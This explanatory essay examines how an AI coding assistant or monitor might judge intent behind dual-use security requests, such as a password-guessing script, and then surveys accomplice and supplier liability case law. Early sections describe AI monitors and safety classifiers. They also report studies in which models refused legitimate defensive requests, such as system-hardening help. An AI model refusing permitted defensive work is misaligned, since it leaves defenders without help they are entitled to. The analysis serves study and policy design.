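# What an AI assistant should infer about intent from the surrounding work context

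## The same request can come from honest and harmful projects

An AI assistant that helps with software will sometimes receive a request that would serve an honest project and a criminal one equally well. Security work produces many such requests because defenders study and use attackers' techniques. The assistant, or a person or program that oversees it, then has to judge what the work is for. The wording of the request rarely settles this. Further evidence comes from the project's files and history, the reasons the user gives, and the permission the user claims to have. The obvious place to look for standards is how judges and moral philosophers have treated a similar problem, in which a shopkeeper or landlord supplies something ordinary and a customer commits a crime with it.

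### One request, two repositories

A user asks a coding assistant for a script that tries a list of usernames and passwords against a login page. The user could make the same request in two different repositories. A repository is the folder that holds a software project, usually with a record of every change and who made it.

Repository A belongs to a security firm. It has a three-year history of changes made under the names of the firm's staff. It also contains a signed scope document, in which a client lists the systems the firm may attack. The target is a staging server, a copy of a website that its owners use to test changes before releasing them to the public.

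Repository B was created yesterday and holds customer addresses from several unrelated companies. Its README, the text file that introduces a project, contains the words "authorised test".

Most people would call A honest and B suspect, and they could be wrong about either. In A, an employee of the firm might point the finished script at a site the client never mentioned, or a thief might have copied the whole folder, including the scope document. B might be the first day's work of a consultant investigating a leak of customer records for the companies that lost them. These explanations are less likely than the obvious ones, and how much less likely depends on how often honest and harmful projects look like this.

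A dual-use request is one that could help both honest and harmful users. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four classes: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes password guessing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points). According to Anthropic, the honest case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and under what authorisation. Authorisation means permission from someone entitled to give it, so a client can authorise a test of its own login page but not of a competitor's.

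Milder requests can also come from either kind of project. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be a developer's routine check or an intruder's first step. They argue that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from the request alone. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that vocabulary helps little, since a defender who asks how malware persists on a machine uses the same words as an attacker.

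Any difference between A and B therefore lies in the work context, which is everything around a request that bears on its purpose, including files, history, instructions, earlier conversation and setting. This includes the stated purpose, which is what the user says the task is for. The words "authorised test" in B are both a stated purpose and a claim of authorisation, and anyone can type them.

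Another part is provenance, meaning where a project or file came from, who made it, and how anyone can check. In a demonstration on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, one developer records a change under another's name and email address, and the hosting service GitHub displays it as the other person's work. The staff names in A's history are therefore weaker evidence than they look, unless the staff signed their changes cryptographically. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes how the service labels such signatures as verified, partially verified or unverified. Similarly, SLSA, a standard for software supply chain security, is meant to let people trace finished programs securely back to their source.

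### What a coding assistant can read

A language model has no direct access to the user's computer. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the model requests a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command, and the tool carries out the action. The result is returned to the model and informs its next step.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the assistant can access this way: the project's files, any command the user could run, the recent change history, a file of standing instructions, and notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions. In A, the assistant could open the scope document and compare the systems listed there with the address of the login page. In B, it could open the customer list. But the assistant looks for files that seem relevant to the task, and a short script may require no search, so it may not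 read the one file that would change its assessment.

The assistant also loses context over time. Each new session starts without the earlier conversations, and within a long session the program condenses older material into a summary, which can leave out detailed instructions from the start. If a user announces a criminal plan on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, the assistant can't see that plan unless it saved a note.

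Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has narrower defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands that Codex runs have no network access unless the user allows it, and its web search uses a stored index of pages instead of the live web. Codex might find the client from A's scope document in that index, but it could not phone the client.

An assistant can't tell from a folder who the user is, whether the client really signed the scope document, or where the finished script will go. People can check some of this with evidence that nobody would expect to find in the repository. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on certain Claude models for approved security professionals. Individual applicants show a government photo ID, and organisations add their business registration number. A company's own team of authorised attackers must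 also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

A monitor is a separate system or person that reviews what users ask and what the assistant does, looking for misuse. It may see more or less than the assistant does. Claude Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, and Anthropic adds offline monitoring. In Codex, a user can switch on an AI agent that assesses the risk of an action and how far the user has authorised it. This reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so with the other settings at their defaults, Codex could write the password script inside the project folder without review. The reviewer would first become involved when Codex asked for network access to run the script.

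### The user's intent and the helper's state of mind

When people ask whether a request "is malicious", they combine two questions that can have different answers. One is whether the user of repository B means to break into other people's accounts. The other is whether the assistant, or a human programmer in its place, believed this and helped anyway. A locksmith who opens a door for a convincing impostor has innocently helped a burglar. A locksmith who believes the customer is a burglar and still opens the door has behaved badly, even if the customer lives there.

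The same context can matter more to one question than to the other. The customer addresses in B count against the user whether or not anyone opens the file, but they count against the helper only if the helper saw them, or perhaps should have looked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, draws on this difference. It says that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves, and that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. A helper who reasonably believed the lie is less to blame, though the user's intent is just as bad.

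Criminal law has terms that can describe a helper's state of mind. The state of mind required for guilt is called *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many US states have adopted at least in part, replaces older, vaguer terms with four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Each applies to a particular element of an offence, such as the person's conduct, the surrounding circumstances or the result. A hardware shop's sale of a crowbar that is later used in a burglary can illustrate how the four differ.

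A person acts with purpose towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object". For example, a shopkeeper acts with purpose if he wants a rival's shop burgled and gives a crowbar to a man who will do it.

Knowledge of a result means being aware that it is practically certain to follow. Suppose a regular customer tells a shopkeeper which door he will force tonight. The shopkeeper is sure he will do it and has no desire for the break-in to happen, but sells him a crowbar at the usual price.

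Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. For example, a stranger asks a shopkeeper which bar would open a shop shutter with the least noise. It occurs to the shopkeeper that the man may be planning a burglary, but he sells him the bar anyway.

Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the person fails to notice it when he should have. The stranger asks the same question, but the shopkeeper is distracted and suspects nothing, though a reasonable person would have. The lapse must be gross to count as negligence.

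The states of mind are ranked, so where a law requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough. Where a law names no state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, so the absent-minded shopkeeper is not guilty. The Code also defines knowledge of existing facts and of future results differently, which matters a good deal for repositories. A person knows an existing fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is not. Knowing a future result requires awareness that it is practically certain. A programmer who thinks A's scope document is very probably a forgery therefore "knows" of the forgery in the Code's sense, but may not know that anyone will break into an account.

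These labels describe mental states, which are not enough on their own to convict anyone. Legal systems differ on whether a helper must share the criminal's purpose or only know of it. Nobody has settled, also, whether an AI model has beliefs or aims in the sense the Code assumes. A narrower reading of the labels avoids that dispute by considering only what information the model had and what it treated as likely in its reasoning and actions.

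### Two errors and who pays for them

An assistant that answers dual-use requests can make two errors, helping a harmful user or refusing an honest one (a false refusal). Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from a firm that works on AI security, argues that any policy will inevitably produce both. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people send the password request from folders just like B, and that 100 of them are honest. Helping everyone would assist 900 harmful users, while refusing everyone would turn away 100 honest ones. Because the assistant has the same evidence in all 1,000 cases, it cannot tell which users are honest, and only better evidence would reduce both errors together. For this reason, Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that suits them as a group.

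When the assistant helps a harmful user, it mainly harms people outside the conversation. In B, they would be the account holders and the companies they do business with, none of whom had any say in the decision. The assistant's developer may also face legal action or damage to its reputation.

A false refusal harms the honest user first, then anyone who depends on that user's work. The firm in A loses time, and its client's login page may go untested. Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse such users, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague advice in 12.2 per cent of cases, and in 43.8 per cent of those about system hardening, the work of closing off a machine's weak points. Newer models may do better or worse. Campbell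 and colleagues add that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can turn to tools without safeguards while defenders inside organisations rely on the safeguarded ones. That argument is strong where the help is easy to get elsewhere but weaker where one model can do what others cannot, which is the reason Anthropic gives for blocking Fable 5 from searching for the most deeply hidden software flaws.

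One harmful success may outweigh many mistaken refusals, so counting errors is not enough to choose between policies. Linder and colleagues observe that the value of helping defenders accumulates across many users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Anthropic says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one requester in a million could do harm with them, and may carry out others even if most requesters intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. It also warns Claude against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Researchers have begun to measure both compliance with risky requests and refusal of legitimate defensive ones, as in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tests.

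For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to accept more false refusals by setting a wide "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Credential attacks are among the high-risk uses beyond that margin, which the company expects to block for everyone until it can better limit access to known good actors. The classifiers are therefore meant to block the password request in both repositories A and B, regardless of the scope document.

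## Must a helper intend the crime, or only know of it?

A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man he knows will use it in a burglary tonight has helped a burglar. Courts have disagreed for more than a century about whether that makes him guilty of the burglary. The question belongs to the law of accomplices, people who share liability for a crime because they helped or encouraged the main offender, the person who commits it. (Lawyers call the main offender the "principal", a word that AI developers use for users and operators.)

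### An act of help and a state of mind

Girgis (2013) explains in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability* that a court convicts an accomplice of the main offender's own crime, not a lesser crime of helping, so someone who never touched the victim can be convicted of murder.

The prosecution must prove both an act of help or encouragement and a state of mind. The act can be very slight. According to Girgis, it need not have caused the crime, so long as it could have contributed, and a lookout at a robbery counts even if he only stands there and watches.

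Accomplice liability has limits. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018), which proposes new rules on accomplices for the US capital, gives the example of someone who opens a window for an intruder who doesn't notice and comes in through the door. Under the draft, the person who opened the window is not an accomplice to the trespass, although the Model Penal Code does count attempts to help. Somebody also has to commit the crime, or at least attempt it. If the customer leaves the crowbar in his shed and forgets about it, the shopkeeper is not an accomplice.

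Almost any act can count as help, so the required state of mind has to separate accomplices from bystanders and ordinary tradespeople. American judges have never settled what it should be. Girgis reproduces Baruch Weiss's tally of rulings on whether knowing of the crime is enough. The Supreme Court ruled that it was in 1870, implied the same in 1947, and ruled that it wasn't in 1949. In 1961 it ruled that knowledge was enough for someone who gave substantial help. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, implied in 1995 that knowledge is always enough and ruled in 1998 that it isn't.

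### Counterfeit notes and stolen silver

The best-known statement of the purpose rule comes from a case about counterfeit money. A man named Peoni sold forged banknotes to Regno in the Bronx, and Regno sold them to Dorsey, who tried to spend them in Brooklyn. All three knew the notes were fake. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of them. They argued that Dorsey's possession was a natural consequence of the first sale, because Peoni knew Regno would probably resell the notes.

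In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand accepted that this argument would succeed in a civil case, where an innocent person who bought the notes from Dorsey could sue Peoni for the loss. For criminal liability, he reviewed centuries of English and American definitions of an accessory, an older word for an accomplice, and concluded that liability did not depend on how probable the crime was. In the key passage, quoted in Garvey's *Reading Rosemond*, Hand wrote that the helper must take part in the venture "as in something he wishes to bring about". Peoni did not care whether Regno spent the notes himself or sold them, so he was not an accomplice to Dorsey's possession. Garvey finds the opinion's fame puzzling, since it is only three pages long and lawyers still argue about what it decided.

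Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, took the opposite view two years later in *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun had sold stolen silverware in New York to a man called Zucker, who dealt with pawnbrokers in the South. Zucker took the silver to a pawnshop in Charlotte, North Carolina, and prosecutors charged both men with transporting stolen goods across state lines. Backun hadn't transported the silver himself, but he knew it was stolen and that Zucker would take it south.

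The court held that a seller is an accomplice if he knows that the buyer will use the goods to commit a felony, meaning a serious crime. It reasoned mainly that someone who knowingly gave a felon the means to commit a crime as a gift would undoubtedly be guilty, and it saw no reason why taking payment should improve his position. A man who knowingly sold a gun for use in a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he got full price for it. The court also reasoned that because the seller could have refused, he assents to the crime by going ahead with the sale. It rejected the idea that an accomplice needs a stake in the outcome.

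Neither case is a good test of the difference between the two rules. Peoni thought a resale was likely but wasn't sure of it, so a strict knowledge rule might have cleared him too. Backun might well have lost under the purpose rule, since the silver had no market in New York and the court found that he wanted to sell it to Zucker because Zucker would take it out of the state.

The crowbar sale shows the difference between the rules more clearly, because the shopkeeper is certain the burglary will happen but doesn't want it to. He is not an accomplice under Hand's rule, because he didn't act to make the burglary succeed, but he is one under the Fourth Circuit's rule, because he knew about it and could have refused the sale. If he had wanted the burglary, he would be guilty under both.

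Girgis thinks the knowledge rule covers too many people and the purpose rule too few. His example against the knowledge rule is a cashier who sells a hammer to please a supervisor, believing the buyer will use it in a break-in. The cashier may deserve blame, and perhaps conviction for a separate offence, but has no inclination to help the break-in succeed. A knowledge rule would also restrict many everyday acts, since most people contribute in small ways to what others do. His example against the purpose rule is a getaway driver who was paid in advance and no longer cares whether the burglary takes place. Girgis would still count him as an accomplice.

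Under Girgis's own test, an accomplice must intend the other person to form or keep a plan to commit the crime, and must not expect or intend the plan to fail. The driver earns his fee only because somebody plans a burglary, so he, unlike the cashier, would encourage a burglar who wavered. Girgis concedes that small changes to the facts can lead to the same result in both cases. A driver who could keep the money whatever happened might have no more reason than the cashier to hold the burglar to his plan.

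### How the Model Penal Code came to require purpose

The American Law Institute had to decide whether to require purpose or only knowledge when it wrote the Model Penal Code. Under its tentative draft of 1953, either could have made a person an accomplice. He would have been liable if he acted with the purpose of promoting the crime, or if he knew that someone was committing or planning it and knowingly gave substantial help. The word "substantial" would have excluded people who contributed only trivially. The drafters' hard cases included people in ordinary business, such as a landlord who knows that a tenant is using the premises for crime.

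The Institute rejected the part covering people who knowingly give substantial help. Section 2.06 of the finished Code covers a person who asks another to commit the crime, or who aids, agrees to aid or tries to aid in planning or committing it. In each case the person must act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. The section therefore doesn't cover the crowbar seller who only knows of the buyer's plan, even if the crowbar is a substantial help.

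The D.C. Commission made the same choice in its draft. In its example, a car salesman talks a customer into buying a car, knowing the customer will use it to rob a bank. The salesman is not an accomplice unless he also wants to promote the robbery. This is a lenient result for someone who pushed the sale, and it shows how much knowing help the purpose rule leaves outside accomplice liability.

Some reformers have proposed positions in between. Garvey describes one, similar to the rejected draft, that would require only knowledge if the help was substantial but purpose if it was trivial. Another would make the requirement depend on the crime, so that knowledge would be enough for murder but not for a minor offence.

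### Rosemond and the chance to walk away

The US Supreme Court returned to the problem in 2014, in a case about a drug deal. Justus Rosemond and two others drove to a park in Utah to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer ran off with the drugs, and either Rosemond or his companion Joseph got out of the car and fired a gun. Witnesses disagreed about which of them it was. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun during a drug crime and argued that even if Joseph had fired, Rosemond was his accomplice. The jury convicted Rosemond without saying which account it accepted, and the judge added ten years to his sentence.

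In *Rosemond v. United States*, Rosemond argued that he could be an accomplice to the gun crime only if he had wanted a companion to use a gun. Kagan (2014), writing for the majority, disagreed. She quoted Hand's formula with approval, but held that a person intends a criminal scheme if he actively takes part in it knowing its extent and character, whether he joins "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

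Kagan required the helper to know of the gun in advance, while he can still try to change the plan or, failing that, walk away. If he goes ahead instead, that decision shows his intent. The trial judge had told the jurors that it was enough if Rosemond took part in the deal and knew that his companion used a gun, without telling them when he had to know it. They could have convicted him even if he first learned of the gun when he heard the shots.

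Her example is a man who joins a drug sale on the condition that nobody brings a gun. During the sale he notices one badly hidden in a companion's jacket. Running away might start a shooting, and finishing the sale might be the only safe course, so a jury could find that he never intended an armed deal. Justice Alito disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, he thought a helper who learns of the gun late and carries on has a guilty enough state of mind, and should have to prove a defence that excuses him.

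In a footnote that Garvey quotes, Kagan left open the case of people who only "incidentally facilitate" a crime, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". Garvey suggests that this may lead to two standards, with knowledge enough for active participants and purpose required for incidental helpers. Peoni, whose notes reached Dorsey through someone else, looks more like the gun-shop owner than like Rosemond, so on this reading Hand's rule and the new one can both be correct. However, the Court did not adopt Garvey's suggestion, which also doesn't specify how much help turns a supplier into a participant.

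### Intending to help without wanting the crime

English courts ask whether the helper intended to assist, a test that covers more people than the similar-sounding purpose rule. In *National Coal Board v. Gamble* (1959), an employee of the Board weighed a lorry full of coal and told the driver that it was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the employee gave him the weighbridge ticket that completed the sale. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the haulage firm's offence, even though the Board did not need the lorry to be overloaded. One of the judges, Patrick Devlin, reasoned that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he is interested only in the profit and does not care whether the victim dies.

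In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment on accomplices, Hughes and Toulson (2016) cite *Gamble* for the rule that a helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. They add that a person can intend to assist an offence without positively intending it to happen, and suggest that an arms supplier might be an example. The supplier means to equip the gunman but may have no view about whether the gunman ever fires.

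A helper can be guilty even if he hopes the crime will not take place. The Law Society of Scotland's *Supreme Court restates English joint enterprise law* describes this as conditional intention. Someone takes part in one crime on the basis that his companions may commit a further one if they need to, while hoping that they won't. The helper also doesn't have to know exactly which offence he is assisting. Hughes and Toulson discuss a member of a paramilitary group who guided a car to a country inn in Northern Ireland. He knew the men in it planned a violent attack, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. The courts held that this knowledge was enough.

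*Jogee* is best known for changing the role of foresight. For about thirty years, English courts had applied a rule to people who set out to commit a crime together. If one of them committed a second crime, another who had foreseen that he might do so, and carried on anyway, was guilty of it too. Jogee had encouraged a companion during a confrontation in which the companion stabbed someone to death, and a jury directed under that rule convicted Jogee of murder. The UK Supreme Court (2016) decided that the earlier cases were wrong. Foresight is now only evidence of an intention to assist, though it can be strong evidence, and the jury must decide whether that intention existed.

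A jury can more easily decline to find intent when a helper foresaw the crime only as a possibility than when the helper foresaw it as certain. Dyson (2017), in *Ever working in practice, but never in theory*, writes that intention in English law ranges from desiring a result to, in rare cases, foreseeing it as virtually certain. Judges almost never define intention for juries. Dyson, who advised both appellants in *Jogee*, thinks that juries may find the new test easier to use but doubts that its underlying ideas of fault are strong enough to support it.

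### The act, the crime and the circumstances

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the helper's state of mind as a single thing. A helper has one attitude to his own act, another to the main offender's act, and others to the circumstances and results of the crime. Suppose a programmer writes a script for trying passwords, and a user runs it against a website whose owner has not agreed to a test.

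The programmer must have given the help deliberately. Girgis treats this as a modest requirement, met if she is aware and in control of what she is doing. If she saved the script to a public folder by mistake and the user found it there, she is not an accomplice, even if she would gladly have sold it to him.

The purpose and knowledge rules differ on what attitude the helper must have toward the user's act, running the script against the site. The lack of the owner's permission is a circumstance of that act, and she could be wrong only about that. For example, she might believe a forged document in which the owner agrees to the test, and so want the script to work when the user runs it tonight, as she knows the user will. She then intends to help with something she thinks is lawful.

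Hughes and Toulson describe a similar mistake in a case from 1950. A firm of solicitors acted for a builder who was selling a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Two of the partners did not know the buyer had already paid the extra money, and the court quashed their convictions for aiding the sale, even though they had deliberately worked on the sale.

The rules also differ on how sure the helper must be of such a fact. English law requires knowledge. Under the D.C. draft, the helper must want the circumstance to exist or be practically certain that it does, even if the main offender could be guilty with a less culpable state of mind. Girgis assumes that the helper needs whatever state of mind the crime requires of the main offender. Garvey notes that the Model Penal Code leaves the question to the courts. These differences matter a great deal in security work, where so much depends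 on the owner's permission.

Section 2.06 has a simpler rule for results, such as a death. The helper must have the state of mind about the result that the offence itself requires. The D.C. Commission's draft works in a similar way, and the Commission gives the example of a drunk man who hands another man a knife and urges him to throw it at somebody for the thrill. If the knife kills someone, the drunk man may be guilty only of manslaughter, because he was reckless about the death, while the thrower is guilty of murder if he meant to kill.

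Garvey doubts that the same distinctions can reconcile *Rosemond* with *Peoni*, because using or carrying a gun is something the offender does. If the gun were instead a circumstance of the drug deal, a helper might have to want the deal but need only know of the gun.

### A helper who is certain and does not care

Now suppose the user tells the programmer the truth. He shows her a list of stolen passwords and says he will use the script tonight to get into other people's accounts. She has no doubt that he means it, and she doesn't care. She writes the script for her usual fee, and he breaks into the accounts.

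Under Hand's rule and section 2.06, she is not an accomplice to the break-in, because she did not act in order to make it succeed. A jury might still convict her, because jurors can infer purpose from knowledge, as Rosemond himself conceded, and may not believe she was indifferent. Girgis's test would also clear her, unless she was ready to encourage the user if he began to hesitate.

Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, she is guilty if the break-in is a felony. The Institute's 1953 draft would probably have covered her too, because a working script is substantial help to someone who could not have written one.

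In England she is probably guilty too. Hughes and Toulson write that a person is an accessory if they are aware that someone is going to commit an offence and deliberately assist it. Under *Gamble*, her indifference is no defence.

Under *Rosemond*, the answer depends on what else she does. If she only sells the script, she resembles the gun-shop owner, about whom the Court expressed no view. If she stays online that night to repair the script each time the website blocks it, she looks much more like an active participant who knows the whole plan, and her knowledge would be enough. If the user had told her about the stolen passwords only after the break-in, she would have had no chance to refuse and would not be an accomplice.

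## When supplying ordinary goods or services counts as helping a crime

The programmer who sold the password script had heard the whole plan from her customer. Suppliers seldom hear that much or admit it when they do, so prosecutors usually have to prove what a supplier knew and wanted from sales records, prices and the nature of the goods. Three American cases, about suppliers to bootleggers, a corrupt doctor and prostitutes, show how courts infer this. More recently, judges have faced a similar problem with companies that serve millions of people, some of whom are bound to be breaking the law.

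### Sugar for the stills of Utica

In 1937 and 1938, about 22 illegal stills operated within 50 miles of Utica, New York. Local traders sold the distillers the sugar and yeast they needed to make alcohol, and the cans they sold it in. Prosecutors charged 68 people with a single conspiracy, which under the federal statute required an agreement to commit a crime and at least one party acting on it. A jury convicted 16 still operators and five suppliers.

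The evidence against the suppliers came largely from their order books. According to *United States v. Falcone* (1940), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Joseph Falcone bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in six and a half months and sold them to three wholesale grocers. Officials later found some of the bags at illegal stills. Alberico, a partner in one of the grocery firms, bought over half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937. He bought very little after officials raided the stills in April, but his purchases rose again when the stills restarted in September.

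The appeals court reversed the convictions of all five suppliers, even though it assumed they knew where their goods were going. Learned Hand, who had written the *Peoni* opinion two years earlier, reasoned that a supplier must promote the criminals' venture and "make it his own" to join their crime. Carrying on a lawful trade is not enough, even if he knows that others will misuse its products.

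Nicholas Nole, who sold yeast and cans, looked worse than the other suppliers because he had registered his yeast company in a cousin's name. Prosecutors offered this as a sign of guilty knowledge. The appeals court thought Nole might just as well have believed, wrongly, that selling yeast to distillers was itself a crime. Secrecy suggests that a person fears trouble, but it is weaker evidence of what he wants his customers to do.

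In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the suppliers should go free, but for a narrower reason. Justice Stone wrote that the evidence showed, at most, that the suppliers knew their goods would go into illegal alcohol. It did not show that they knew the distillers had agreed to work together, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing it exists. Prosecutors had pointed to meetings at a restaurant where the distillers gathered, but Salvatore Falcone, Joseph's brother, had gone there once to collect money for the Red Cross and once for a monument to Marconi.

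The Court did not say whether the suppliers would have been guilty if they had known of the conspiracy and kept selling. *Falcone* therefore protects suppliers less than it first appears to, and three years later the Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiracy.

### Morphine for a small-town doctor

Direct Sales, a wholesaler in Buffalo, New York, sold medicines by mail. One of its customers was John Tate, a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people, who illegally resold morphine to addicts and dealers. A jury convicted Tate and the company of conspiring to break the federal narcotics law, and the company appealed. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (*United States Reports*, Volume 319, 1943) gives the quantities.

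An average American doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine sulphate a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, which contained roughly 180 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed over that period. In the second half of 1939, he was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the average need and enough for 400 ordinary doses a day. By then he was ordering almost nothing else from the company.

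Direct Sales had also encouraged large orders. It offered 50 per cent discounts on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source, and told it how little morphine an average doctor ordered. The company dropped the 5,000-tablet lots but kept the 1,000-tablet lots, and after that it filled no order from Tate for more than 1,000 tablets.

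In 1939 Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form. Direct Sales sent him 1,000 and advised him to order the other 100 separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000. Of 204 doctors convicted under the narcotics law, about 27 per cent were customers of Direct Sales, although the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers.

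The company argued that it had done no more than the sellers in *Falcone*, who also made lawful sales to people they knew were criminals. Justice Rutledge, writing for the Court, replied that *Falcone* had not protected every seller who knows of a buyer's illegal plans. He also relied on the fact that anyone could buy sugar, while a buyer of morphine had to be registered and use an official order form. He compared this difference to the one between hunting rifles and machine guns, whose normal private buyers are gangsters.

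The restriction made it easier to prove what the company knew. If a grocer's sugar sales suddenly triple, the reason could be innocent, such as a new customer that makes jam. But a doctor's lawful demand for morphine depends on how many patients he has in pain, and no practice in Calhoun Falls could have needed 400 doses a day. Rutledge wrote that large orders and hard selling can be conclusive evidence of knowledge when the goods are restricted, even though they would be innocent or merely suspicious with unrestricted goods.

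The restriction also helped to show what the company wanted. Advertising and discounts can persuade honest households to eat more sugar, but they can't create many more patients who need morphine, so promoting morphine mainly enlarges the illegal market. When Direct Sales pressed Tate to order more, it was promoting illegal sales, because he had almost no lawful sales to expand.

Rutledge's opinion did not make a seller's knowledge of the buyer's intent enough to prove conspiracy, even for restricted goods. A footnote suggests that a seller who knew might escape a conspiracy charge after single or casual sales, or even after a long series of sales if he did nothing to encourage them. The case against Direct Sales combined enormous quantities, years of dealing and active promotion after an official warning, so it is hard to tell whether the quantities alone would have been enough.

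### Lauria's answering service

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service, which took messages for its customers. In January 1965, a policewoman calling herself Stella Weeks signed up and hinted broadly that she was a prostitute. The office manager assured her the service was discreet. The following month, Weeks complained to Lauria that she had lost two "tricks" (customers) because of missed calls. He defended the service and said his business was taking messages.

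After his arrest, Lauria told the police that he had only nine or ten prostitutes on his books, while a competitor had sixty or seventy. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He admitted knowing that a customer named Terry was a prostitute, because he had used her services, and that she paid for 500 calls a month. A grand jury charged Lauria and three women with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The trial judge threw out the charges, and the prosecution appealed.

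In *People v. Lauria* (1967), Judge Fleming of the California Court of Appeal wrote that the prosecution had to prove both that Lauria knew of the illegal use of his service and that he intended to further it. Knowledge was easy to prove. A business may normally assume that its customers obey the law, but Lauria had admitted that some of his did not.

Intent was harder to prove. The simplest proof would have been direct evidence, such as a supplier advising customers on how to use his service for crime. The court decided a companion case, *People v. Roy*, on evidence of that kind. Lauria had given no such advice, so Fleming looked through earlier cases and found three circumstances that allow a court to infer intent from knowledge.

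The supplier may have a stake in the crime. In a 1957 English case, a man let his room to a convicted prostitute from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly inflated rent. He could charge that much only because of what she used the room for. In Lauria's case, the prosecution offered no evidence that he charged prostitutes more than anyone else.

The goods or services may have no legitimate use. Fleming's examples include a wire service whose racing information was useful only to illegal bookmakers, and a manufacturer who sells marked cards to casinos. The customer can also make the purpose of an ordinary service clear. In 1763, an attorney drew up ordinary apprenticeship papers transferring a girl from a musician to Sir Francis Delaval, who wanted her for prostitution. Lord Mansfield reasoned that the attorney must have known Delaval had no means of teaching music, and so must have known the real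 purpose. Answering services, by contrast, had plenty of honest customers who received calls at odd hours, such as the nurses, night-club entertainers and faith healers Fleming mentions.

The volume of business may be out of proportion to any lawful demand. One buyer may take far more than he could lawfully use, as Tate did, or illegal buyers may make up a large share of the seller's trade, as with a London directory that consisted almost entirely of prostitutes' advertisements. The prosecution had no evidence of an unusual volume in Lauria's case.

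According to Fleming, each circumstance matters because it gives the supplier a "special interest" in the crime. The seller of marked cards would have no business if gamblers stopped cheating. But a special interest differs from an ordinary profit only in degree. Lauria would also have lost customers, though perhaps only nine or ten, if the women had changed their occupation.

### How the seriousness of the crime matters

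Fleming also found cases in which courts convicted suppliers with no special interest. In *Regina v. Bainbridge* (1959), an English court upheld the conviction of a man who supplied oxygen-cutting equipment to someone he knew would use it to break into a bank. Fleming concluded that courts may infer intent from knowledge alone when the crime is serious enough. An answering service that knowingly took messages for kidnappers collecting a ransom might be guilty on that basis, and so might a petrol seller who knew the buyer was making firebombs.

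He conceded that the same logic could apply to crimes of every kind, but he refused to extend it to misdemeanours, the less serious class of offence, which included prostitution. The law had long punished people for concealing felonies they knew about, but never for concealing misdemeanours. He also worried that if ordinary people policed petty offences, the disruption to everyday life would outweigh the benefit. He left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony.

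Calling this an inference of intent is a little misleading. A supplier who keeps serving a kidnapper may share the kidnapper's aims, since most people would refuse, but he may just want the money. Fleming's reasons concern what citizens owe one another more than what the supplier is thinking. In effect, a supplier who learns of a grave crime has a duty to stop supplying, and a court may treat him as intending the crime if he doesn't.

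The court upheld the dismissal of the charges because it had no direct evidence of intent and no sign of a special interest, and the crime was a misdemeanour. Fleming pointed out that the state could still license answering services or make it an offence to provide one in aid of prostitution. California already made it an offence to knowingly let an apartment for that purpose. Legislators can thus punish knowing supply without requiring proof that the supplier wanted the crime.

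If the customer's planned break-in is a felony, the programmer is in a worse position under *Lauria* than Lauria himself was. She charged her usual fee and the script has legitimate uses, but a court might infer her intent from her knowledge alone.

### From conspirators to accomplices

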